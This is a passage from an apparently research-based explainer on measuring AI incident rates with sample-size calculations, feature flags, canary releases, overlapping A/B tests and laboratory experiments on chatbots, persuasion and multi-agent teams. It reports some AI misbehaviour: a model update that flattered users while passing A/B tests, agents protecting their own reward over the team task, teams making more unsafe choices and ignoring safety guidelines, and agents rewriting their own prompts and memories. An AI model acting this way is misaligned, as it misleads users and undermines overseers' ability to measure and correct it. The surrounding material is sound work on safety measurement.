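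They propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases fall nearer the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for a small model of 0.6 billion parameters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also applies extreme value theory. It uses 30% of its 7,725 harmful prompts to forecast the other 70%, so it extrapolates by a factor of only about two.

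### How many sessions a comparison needs

Once incidents do occur, the developer can compare rates directly. The number of incidents in a group of *n* sessions follows a Poisson distribution if incidents are independent. Its variance equals its mean, so a measured rate has a variance of λ/*n*, where λ is the true rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates λ₁ and λ₂ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

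*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 10 and 20 per million, the required sample size is 7.85 × 30/100 million, or about 2.35 million sessions in each group.

Detecting an interaction takes four groups. If the rate doubles only when the new audience and browsing are combined, the groups have rates of 10, 10, 10 and 20, and the variances of the four measured rates sum to 50/*n*. The interaction is again 10, so each group needs 7.85 × 50/100, or about 3.9 million sessions. Gelman's factor of 16 does not apply to an interaction this large.

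| Comparison | Sessions per group | Sessions in all | Time at 4 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 20 per million | 2.35 million | 4.7 million | 8 days |
| Interaction at those rates | 3.9 million | 15.7 million | 4 weeks |
| 0.1 against 0.2 per million | 235 million | 470 million | 2.3 years |
| Interaction at those rates | 390 million | 1.57 billion | 7.5 years |

If incident rates are 100 times lower, the developer needs 100 times as many sessions but the same number of incidents, about 70 for the simple comparison and nearly 200 for the interaction. Waiting for that many may be acceptable for minor faults, but no responsible developer would wait for 70 serious injuries to learn the cause.

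The table assumes that incidents are independent, which is optimistic. If each successful attacker causes five incidents, the variance is five times the mean and every figure in the table should be five times as large.

For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the bias, which needs far fewer sessions. They add that this would not be enough if the failures come from new abilities that were not used in old conversations, which is a serious limitation for a developer that has just added a feature.

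### When growth changes the rate itself

Growth in volume can also change the incident rate, which this section has so far treated as constant. When it does, volume is itself a cause. The hypothetical developer's table of three explanations left this out.

The mix of uses may shift even if the developer does not open the system to new groups, since later users of a product often want different things from it than early users do. Williams and colleagues measured how much a shift in conversations alone can matter. In the same test environment, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. For the worst affected of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5, more than the doubling in the invented example, with no change of model or features. However, the researchers did not attribute the difference to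 growth in use, and the conversations also contained earlier replies from whichever model was live at the time.

The same researchers found that rates drifted during a single deployment. For the median category, this drift was larger than the difference between one model's deployment and the next. Changes to the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, may explain part of it. A developer that compares one week before an expansion with one week after could therefore mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the expansion.

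Growth also makes a system more attractive to attackers. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to prepare, succeeds in one session out of 100,000 and earns $500 per success. It would earn $5,000 a week at 1 million weekly sessions and $20,000 at 4 million. An attacker who expects the developer to block the attack within a week would therefore target only the larger deployment. The attack adds 10 incidents per million sessions, enough to double the invented developer's rate without any contribution from the audience or browsing. Forecasts made from past prompts would not account for it, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

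Growth in volume can raise the incident rate by outpacing human review. Suppose a filter flags one session in 1,000, and reviewers can check 1,000 flagged sessions a week and stop the harm in time. Each million sessions contains 20 dangerous ones that the filter flags and 10 that it misses. At 1 million sessions a week, the reviewers check every flag, and the incident rate is 10 per million. At 4 million, they check a quarter of the flags, so 60 of the 80 dangerous sessions that were flagged get through, along with the 40 that the filter missed, and the rate is 25 per million. The rate stays flat until there are more flags than reviewers can check and then climbs, so the rise may coincide with a launch that contributed only by adding sessions. Logging the share of flags reviewed each week would make this visible.

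Comparing users with and without browsing in the same week measures the effect of browsing at the current volume. It does not show the effect of volume, because both groups depend on the same reviewers and face the same attackers.

Incidents can also arise from interactions between agents, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. *N* agents can form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents can form about 500,000 pairs and 2,000 can form about 2 million. If some incidents arise only when two agents interact, and each pair remains as likely to meet as before, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples those incidents and doubles the rate per agent. Agents can also act together in larger groups, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, though that happened during an evaluation and not through growth in customer use.

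Finally, the number of reports can rise while the rate of incidents stays the same. Suppose the true rate stays at 40 per million, but users report a quarter of incidents before the expansion and half afterward because of press coverage and a more prominent complaint button. The recorded rate then rises from 10 to 20 per million, as in the invented example.

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem, since doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies against using these reports to classify how common a side effect is. If a side effect emerged only after approval, it advises them to apply the rule of three to the earlier trials, even though this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

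AI developers can often inspect sessions directly instead of relying on user reports, an option drug companies mostly lack. Williams and colleagues ran the same automated graders on conversations before and after release, so users' willingness to complain did not affect the result. But they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic, or 30 per million. The invented developer's incidents are rarer. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would contain about one of them before the expansion and two after, and confirming the doubling would require grading about 2.35 million sessions from each period.

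## Live tests on users: feature flags, canary releases and overlapping A/B tests

To run a factorial test of an AI system, developers need to randomly assign users to every combination of changes and observe them over the same weeks. Online companies already test web pages and search results this way, and AI developers can use the same tools.

### How a flag assigns users

A feature flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without a new software release. Suppose the invented developer wants 5% of its users to have browsing. When a user opens the assistant, the software joins the user's ID to the browsing flag's seed, a piece of text assigned to that flag. It then applies a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The last two digits of the number put the user in one of 100 buckets, and the flag turns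 browsing on for buckets 0 to 4.

Each user gets the same version on every visit, and the developer doesn't have to store a list of who has which version. Raising the share to 20% adds buckets 5 to 19, and the original 5% keep the version they had. Because the hash is unrelated to a user's age, job or habits, the groups with and without browsing differ, apart from browsing, only by chance. Comparing two such groups is an A/B test, in which the users with the change are the treatment group and the others are the control group.

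The seed matters once the developer adds a second flag, for instance one that lets the assistant act without approval for 5% of users.

| Users with | Same seed for both flags | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 95% | 90.25% |
| Browsing only | 0 | 4.75% |
| Unapproved action only | 0 | 4.75% |
| Both changes | 5% | 0.25% |

If two A/B tests assign users with the same seed, the same users get both changes, and the effects can't be separated however long the tests run. With different seeds, some users get both changes, some get only one or the other, and some get neither. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) describes how large platforms sort tests into layers. Each layer shuffles the users again with its own seed, so one user can be in a test from every layer. Two changes that would break each other can go into the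 same layer, where no user gets both.

### Comparing a canary with a control

A canary release gives a change to a small share of traffic first. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, gives the example of a new version of a web service that fails on 20% of requests. With 5% of traffic on the new version, the whole service fails on only 1% of requests, which engineers might not notice. They see the problem when they split the figures by version, because the canary fails on 20% of requests and the control (the rest of the service) on almost none.

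The control has to run at the same time as the new version. The chapter warns against replacing the whole system and comparing it with its own past, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in metrics. After a Monday release, for example, engineers may be comparing a business day with a weekend.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automates these comparisons at Google for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system checks, for instance, whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and it returns a pass or fail after as little as five minutes of data. In its automatic mode, it learns what is normal from past releases, so if a team keeps retrying a dangerous release, the system eventually treats its behavior as normal and stops flagging it.

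Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Running several at once makes it harder for engineers to track the system's state, especially in an emergency, and overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signal. The amount of contamination depends on how traffic is assigned to the canaries. Suppose release A is harmless and release B fails on 20% of requests. If both run on the same 5% of traffic, A's canary also fails on 20% of requests, and A appears to be the cause. If each release's traffic is assigned with a different seed, B reaches 5% of A's canary and 5% of A's control. Both groups then fail on 1% of requests, so the comparison for A stays fair.

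Different seeds don't solve the problem if the failures occur only in requests that get both A and B. If each change goes to 5% of traffic and 20% of requests with both fail, each canary fails on 1% of its requests and its control on almost none, so engineers who read the two results separately would withdraw both releases. They could find the cause by looking at the 0.25% of traffic that has both changes. That works for a failure rate of 20% but not for rare incidents. If the rate is 10 incidents per million sessions in three of the groups and 20 in the group with both changes, two 5% canaries need about 660 million sessions to detect the interaction with 80% power. At 4 million sessions a week, that takes more than three years, compared with four weeks for groups of equal size.

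### How often overlapping tests interact

Companies that run hundreds of tests a day can't give each one its own users without making every test too small, so they put each user in many tests. Any two tests with independent assignment form a two-by-two factorial. Some pairs clearly interact. If one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns the background red, users with both changes can't read it. Microsoft isolates pairs it suspects of conflicting and lets the rest overlap.

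Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, written by Monwhea Jeng, examined how often the rest interact. The study covered four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For a single day on each product, it checked every pair of tests on every metric to see whether the effect of one test differed between the other test's control and treatment users. Each check gave a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no interaction, and there were hundreds of thousands in total. With no interactions, 5% of p-values should fall below 0.05 and 0.1% below 0.001, and the results for all four products were close to this pattern. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the study found no interactions in three products. In the fourth, it found them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric. None of these combinations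 had significant effects in opposite directions in the control and treatment groups.

Jeng acknowledges that the tests may have lacked the power to detect smaller interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other. He argues that this seldom matters, since a team usually only wants to know whether to launch. But the correction for multiple comparisons also makes larger interactions hard to detect. With 300,000 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below about 1 in 6 million, which requires an estimate more than five standard errors from zero. In a test with 80% power for its main effect, an interaction of the same size would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. If such interactions were common, they would still have distorted the overall pattern of p-values, so the study is good evidence that they are not common in these products, but weak evidence about any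 particular pair of tests.

Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, found far more interactions. They analysed 27 tests at one e-commerce company, with nearly 1.8 billion user sessions over four months. On average, each test interacted significantly, at the 5% level, with 21.4% of the 50 tests that overlapped with it most, about four times the share expected by chance. In 71% of the 27 tests, the ordinary estimate of the effect differed significantly from one that allowed for the overlaps.

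Part of the gap between the two studies may come from their methods. Abbasi and colleagues used a looser threshold than Microsoft's corrected one. They also recorded whether a user received the other treatment during the session, whereas Microsoft recorded which group the user was assigned to. Only shoppers who reach the checkout receive a new checkout page, and they may respond differently to any change, so some of the interactions could reflect differences between shoppers. In Abbasi and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary estimates were sound when the overlapping treatments were uncorrelated with the one under study, however strong the interactions, but biased when the treatments were correlated. They describe their case study as illustrative because it comes from a single company.

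Research has also found interactions among three overlapping tests on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) later used data from these tests. Each test assigned users with its own hash function, so all eight combinations of treatment and control occurred.

### LinkedIn's method for users who meet only some tests

Users usually enter a test only when they reach the page or feature it changes, so two tests overlap for only some users. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes LinkedIn's method, which divides users into those who entered only the first test, only the second, or both. The method leaves out users who entered neither, because no launch decision affects them. Within each group, it compares users who had the changes with users who did not, then averages the differences, weighted by group size.

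Suppose that, of the invented developer's users who met at least one test, 50% met only the browsing test, 30% met only the test of unapproved action, and 20% met both. Browsing alone adds 2 incidents per million sessions, unapproved action alone adds 1, and the two together add 10. If everyone has the same number of sessions, launching both changes adds

(0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 3.3

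incidents per million sessions. A developer who looked only at users who met both tests would expect 10. One who looked only at the average would miss that the harm is concentrated in a fifth of users.

The weights are valid only if treatment in one test does not change who enters another. LinkedIn's tool checks this by comparing how many users in the treatment and control groups enter the other test. In one pair of notification tests, the treatment raised the share of users who entered the second test from 4% to 21%, and the extra users may well differ from those who would have entered anyway. The check flagged about 4% of the roughly 50 analyses that Hosseini audited.

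This problem is likely to be more common with AI agents, because an agent chooses some of its own tools. An agent that no longer has to wait for approval may browse more often. The developer can still compare everyone assigned to each combination of features, whether or not they used them. This keeps the groups comparable, though users who never used the features dilute the measured effect.

Hosseini's worked example comes from a page that leads users towards a subscription. One test tried new content for part of the page, and another tried a redesign of the whole page. Analysed separately, the best content raised conversions by 36.9% and the best redesign by 26.2%. Those figures average over whichever versions of the other test the users happened to get. The combined analysis compares each option with the old page:

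| Launch | Change in conversions |
|---|---|
| New content only | +62.3% |
| Redesign only | +48.6% |
| Both | +96.0% |

The company launched both changes. The single effects add up to 110.9%, more than the 96.0% for both together, which suggests that each change does less when the other is present. But the figures may cover different groups of users. The content test reached about 68% of the users who encountered either test, and the redesign reached 91%. If each single effect is an average over only the users who encountered that test, then averaging it over everyone who encountered either test gives roughly 42% and 44%, assuming similar conversion rates beforehand. These add up to 86%, less than 96%, which would suggest that each change does more when the other is present.

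The same issue affects a simulation in Hosseini's appendix. Change A adds 3 to a metric and change B adds 4, but the metric falls by 3 for users who encounter both. Of every 100 users, 21 encounter only A, 21 encounter only B and 9 encounter both. Separate tests, run at the same time or one after the other, show that A and B both help, so the company launches both. Hosseini ranks this as the worst choice, with an average gain of 2.35 compared with 4 for B alone, but those averages cover 51 and 30 users respectively, so the total gain is 120 in either case. The separate tests missed the harm to the 9 users who encounter both changes, and with AI incidents that could be the more serious error.

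About a third of the audited analyses were for debugging. In one case, two tests showed a decline at the same time, and the method traced most of it to a platform migration, so the company did not have to shut down both tests. In another, standard reports attributed an improvement equally to three machine learning models, although one of them was responsible for most of it.

### When users affect one another

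The methods described so far assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which users influence people they are connected to, from competitive ones, in which a change helps some participants in a market at the expense of others. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a recommender trained on everyone's behaviour can also pass the effects of a test on to the control group. In that paper's experiment, the platform treated only 10% of users and updated its models in batches, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

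An AI developer's human reviewers can connect users in the same way. In the earlier example, the reviewers had just enough capacity to review the filter's flags at 1 million sessions a week, when the filter caught 20 dangerous sessions and missed 10. Suppose volume stays at that level and browsing doubles the number of flags, dangerous sessions caught and dangerous sessions missed. The table shows the resulting incidents per million sessions when different shares of users have browsing and all flags go into one queue.

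| Share of users with browsing | Rate without browsing | Rate with browsing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | – | – |
| 5% | 11.0 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 100% | – | 40 | – |

Launching browsing for everyone raises the rate from 10 to 40, but a 5% canary shows a difference of only 11. The canary overloads the reviewers only slightly, and that small overload also raises the rate in the control group. The developer can fix this by giving the canary its own reviewers in proportion to its traffic. With 5% of the review capacity, these reviewers would check half of the canary's flags, and the canary's rate would be the full 40 while the control stayed at 10.

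*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) concludes that spillovers on social media tend to make effects look smaller than they are, and recommends randomising whole networks of connected people. An AI developer could similarly switch a feature on for whole companies or schools, but would then have far fewer independent units to compare.

### Staggered rollouts and holdback groups

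In a staggered rollout, the developer raises the share of users with a change in stages, and the remaining users serve as a control until the share reaches 100%. The stages can also reveal interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) tests for it by tracking users whose own version stays the same as the share grows. If their outcomes change, users may be affecting one another. In the reviewer example, the rate among people without browsing rises from 11.0 to 16.7 between the 5% and 50% stages. A new kind of attack in the same weeks could also cause that rise, so the developer would want to check how many flags the reviewers handled.

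Once every user has a change, the developer can compare incident rates only with those from before the change, unless it has kept a holdback group of users who don't get it. Suppose a developer has 4 million sessions a week and withholds browsing from 5% of its users. Detecting a difference between 20 incidents per million sessions with browsing and 10 without it would take about 870,000 sessions in the holdback group, or just over four weeks. A canary release to 5% of users would take eight weeks, because the small group would then have the higher rate, which is noisier. Both estimates are rough because the holdback group would have only about nine incidents.

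A single holdback group that gets none of the recent changes measures only their combined effect, which leaves the developer with one equation, *a* + *f* + *i*, for two changes. A separate holdback for each change, with its own seed, gives the developer all four combinations, but only 0.25% of users would be without both changes. People in a holdback also go without a useful feature or, if the change is a safety repair, without protection, so a developer that already has good evidence for a repair should give it to everyone.

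### From clicks to harms

Web companies' tests mostly measure frequent events, such as clicks and subscriptions. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), research on canary releases concerns software judged by engagement or system metrics, and few formal studies have examined how the method applies to new model versions while the data the model handles are shifting.

The rarity of serious incidents is alone a serious obstacle to detecting a change in their rate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the invented developer, 10% of traffic for two days is about 114,000 sessions, in which it would expect one incident at the old rate and two at double that rate. Google's automated comparisons would not help either. Davidovič and Beyer note that relative comparisons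 work extremely poorly when a metric is usually zero, as the number of serious harms in a five-minute window would be.

A developer can instead track warning signs that occur more often than incidents, such as attempts to reach a forbidden website or actions blocked by a safety classifier. Tests on these signs give quick results, but they don't directly measure incidents. For example, a change that makes the classifier miss more unsafe actions would reduce the number of blocked actions and look like an improvement.

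Some harms also develop slowly. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a conversation with a language model as a spillover over time, because each reply can affect what the user writes next and how the model then responds. A change can therefore have different effects in its first week than in later months. Short tests also tend to overrepresent heavy users, who are the most likely to use the product while the test is running. Detecting a harm such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot would require keeping a holdback group for months and measuring dependence. OpenAI's A/B tests of a GPT-4o update in 2025 looked favourable even though the update made the model flatter its users.

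Feature flags assign users to test groups, but the person harmed may be someone else, such as a stranger who receives a fraudulent email that an agent wrote. The developer can still count this harm against the group whose session produced it, but only if the victim complains and the complaint can be traced to that session. Many victims will not know which system was involved.

Audience is the hardest axis to test this way, because a feature flag can't change a user's age or other traits. A developer can randomise access instead, for instance by drawing names from a waiting list or opening countries in a random order. Comparing the people admitted with those still waiting shows how access affects that audience, but not why its incident rate differs from that of existing users. It would also be hard to justify randomly admitting people to a risky product if the developer believes they are vulnerable.

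### Canary checks for AI agents

Several 2026 publications propose canary checks designed for agents, whose releases can change much more than the model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a developer may need to track for each release. It cites a recommendation to promote a release in stages: a replay of past work, a sandbox run, a canary, an independent review and then a wider release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, suggests rolling back automatically if data-leak alerts fire or the agent's pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. Incidents are usually too rare to measure in a small canary, but these signals are frequent enough.

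Some agents also rewrite their own prompts, memories and workflows. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes preventing an agent from changing itself during a canary, because the changed agent would no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied agents, looks at whether a hash that identifies the deployed system stays the same throughout the canary. If the agent changes during the canary, a developer who finds more incidents can't tell whether the release or the agent's later changes caused them.

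Lonkar suggests limiting the agent's tools, number of calls, data access and spending during a canary, as well as the canary's share of traffic. These limits reduce the possible harm, but they mean the canary tests a safer combination than the one the developer plans to launch. If the danger comes from combining browsing with payments, a canary without payments won't reveal it.

His proposal also requires a check on the system that grades the agent's performance, which he tested only in a simulation. He simulated campaigns of ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful, with a grader that overrated every update by 0.25 on a scale where the harmful ones lowered performance by 0.10. Without a correction for this bias, at least one harmful update was accepted in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, and with the correction, none was accepted. The corrected method needed larger samples, however. With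 5,000 observations for each measurement, it accepted only about two thirds of the good updates, and with 20,000 it accepted all of them.

Rolling back a release restores the old configuration but doesn't recall an email already sent or reverse a payment already made. Lonkar therefore suggests that a shadow mode, or a mode in which a person approves each action, may be more appropriate than a live canary for agents that can change records or trigger processes in other systems.

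## Laboratory experiments that vary several factors together

Testing a dangerous combination of changes on customers can hurt them. In a laboratory, researchers can simulate emails and payments, recruit volunteers, and test every combination. They can also choose outcomes common enough to measure with a few hundred people or runs. Several recent experiments have tested combinations of factors similar to those that change when a deployment expands, such as how people talk to a chatbot, how its developer trained it, and how many agents work together.

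### Four weeks with a chatbot

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes the conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice, or a voice with a more engaging personality) and one of three daily tasks (discussing a set personal topic, a set non-personal topic, or anything they liked). Crossing the two factors made nine conditions, with an average of 109 people in each.

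In the revised version of the paper, neither the mode nor the task had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, or problematic use. The first version reported that the voice modes looked better than text at first, but that this advantage faded among heavy users.

A trial of this size could have missed moderate effects. The table shows the smallest effect each comparison would detect with 80% power, in standard deviations of the outcome. Adjusting for people's answers at the start of the trial would lower these figures somewhat.

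| Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One mode against another | 327 | 0.22 |
| One of the nine conditions against another | 109 | 0.38 |
| Interaction between two modes and two tasks | 109 in each of four | 0.54 |

The trial therefore gives fair evidence against large average effects of voice, but little evidence about whether voice is worse for people who discuss personal matters. It could reliably detect only interactions larger than half a standard deviation.

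The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever condition they were in. The researchers randomised the mode but not the hours of use, so the trial can't settle why. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, or something else, such as a breakup during the trial, may have caused both.

Comparing only heavy users across modes can also mislead. Suppose the engaging voice has no effect on loneliness but leads lonely people to keep talking when they would have given up on text. Heavy users in the engaging group will then be lonelier than those in the text group, and the voice will look harmful. The first version's finding about heavy users may have this problem. To measure the effect of volume, researchers would have to assign it, for example by randomly giving people different daily limits and comparing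 everyone by their assigned limit, whether or not they reached it.

Assigning people a topic also differs from letting them choose one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used the same kind of modes and topics and classified the resulting conversations. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics, 9.6% among those free to discuss anything, and almost none among those assigned non-personal topics. The instructions clearly changed what people talked about, but more than half of the conversations in the personal condition were not emotional support, so comparing the conditions understates any difference between seeking emotional support from a chatbot and not doing so.

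### Persuasion: model size, training, prompts and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models tried to persuade people of positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

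The experiments separate changes that developers tend to make in the same release, such as increasing a model's scale (the computing power used to train it) and revising its post-training (the later training that shapes how it behaves). To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, and found that ten times the computing power made a model 1.83 percentage points more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so differences between the companies' methods obscured the effect of scale.

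Two versions of GPT-4o show how large those differences can be. Outside estimates put them at the same scale, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers' best-fitting line predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company that released a larger model with new post-training could easily attribute a gain in persuasiveness to the wrong change.

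| Change | Compared with | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, same post-training | The smaller model | +1.83 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | No such selection | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' models | No such selection | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | No fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) |
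| Prompt to provide facts and evidence | Prompt to be as persuasive as possible | +2.29 |
| Information about the user | None | +0.43 |

The reward model in the table predicts how much each possible reply will change the user's mind. The system writes at least 12 replies at each turn and sends the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers tested a small and a large open model with the reward model, with fine-tuning, with both, and with neither, and found no significant interaction between the two methods (p = 0.558).

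The published figures give a rough estimate of how large an interaction the experiment could have missed. The fine-tuning effect of 0.26 has a p-value of 0.230, which implies a standard error of about 0.22. In a balanced test, the interaction's standard error is twice that, or 0.43. The interaction's p-value of 0.558 then implies an estimate of about 0.25, positive or negative, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 1.1 in the same direction. An interaction as large as the reward model's effect of 2.32 is therefore very unlikely, but one half that size falls just outside the interval.

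The reward model helped the open models far more than the companies' models, so it did interact with another factor. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' post-training makes replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. But they did not assign that post-training, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

They also found that the methods that increased persuasion made the models' claims less accurate, which a developer measuring only persuasiveness would miss. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When prompted to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

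### Do errors grow faster than the number of agents?

Teams of AI agents may fail more often than single agents simply because more agents can go wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which each of *n* agents does a separate part of a task and fails independently with probability *p*, and any single failure spoils the result. The team's failure rate then follows the earlier formula for the first incident in *n* sessions. It is never more than *np*, so it grows at most in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents that each fail 1% of the time fail as a team 9.6% of the time. If each fails 20% of the time, the team fails 89% of the time, which is only 4.5 times as often as a single agent.

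*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) provides one result that fits this rule and one that doesn't. In its experiments, agents can look up facts the team needs or protect their own reward. With ten agents running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, each agent was right 96.0% of the time and the team succeeded 68.9% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, the team's success rate would be 0.96¹⁰, or 66%. The team failed about eight times as often as a single agent did, even though the agents had not become worse.

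With Claude Opus 4.8, increasing the group from two agents to ten lowered the rate at which agents looked up facts by 75.3 percentage points and raised the rate of unsafe choices by 66.7 points. Because a rate cannot exceed 100%, the rate of unsafe choices was at most 33.3% with two agents, so it at least tripled. If the rate is measured per agent, five times as many agents made at least 15 times as many unsafe choices. Errors can therefore grow faster than the number of agents, but whether they do depends on the model.

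Agents may also fail together. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents adopt the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. For three models, the majority's influence stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' own leanings had less effect. Errors cluster when agents copy each other, so a developer would see fewer separate incidents than with independent agents, but some incidents would involve most of the group.

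Division of labour can cause harm without any single agent making an error. According to *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), agents in teams tend to stay within their assigned task even when they see a harm they would have dealt with if working alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, two in software and ten in consultancy, in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved better business results but followed the guidelines less closely. This comparison can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their roles, because a team differs from a single agent in both.

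### How the agents are coordinated

The largest crossed experiment on this question is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models in five arrangements on four sets of tasks, and eight of those models on two more sets, for a total of 260 configurations. One arrangement was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers without checking them. In the centralised arrangement, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the decentralised arrangement, the agents debated with each other. The hybrid arrangement combined a lead agent with some direct discussion among agents.

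| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failures relative to a single agent | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| "Trace-level" error amplification | 1 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues define the figure of 17.2 as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents produce. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. For actual task failures, they put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The second row of the table, calculated from their average completion rates, gives 1.18 for independent agents and almost no difference for the others. When their regression accounts for the other measures of coordination, neither error amplification nor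 the number of agents has a significant effect on performance.

The average effect of using a team was also close to zero, at −0.3%, but the effect depended heavily on the type of task. Centralised teams completed 63.1% of the financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, they completed 28.2%, while the single agent completed 56.8%. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can do in parallel, whereas each step of the planning tasks depends on the one before.

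Kim and colleagues varied the arrangement of agents more thoroughly than their number. Their regression covers one to four agents, and only a side experiment with two Google models went up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best there with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The researchers also tried to hold the total computing budget constant, so each agent had less to work with as the team grew. Companies that add agents in live use often add computing power too, so their results may be better than this experiment suggests. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that Kim and colleagues matched budgets only on average and in the maximum number of steps, and described no limit on each run. Its own experiments enforced such a limit.

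The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns rise with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, and extended it to predict 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Turns measure work, not errors, and the extrapolation is risky. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of four, eight and sixteen agents working through a sixteen-step coding task exchanged an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages. The growth had stopped by eight agents, and much of it came from agents introducing themselves to one another.

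Other experiments from 2026 also found that the effect of team size depends on what else is varied:

- *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) kept the model and prompts fixed and crossed the pattern of connections with team sizes from 4 to 100. Only teams in which every agent could message every other reached consensus consistently.
- *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced faults into messages between agents. When evidence failed to arrive, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy, because the evidence could take another route. When the fault hit the earlier request for that evidence, the difference was under one point.
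- *CollabSim* (2026) found that agents' shared understanding fell with group size in one trading game and rose in another. In the second game, the agents appeared to be agreeing that each should look after itself.

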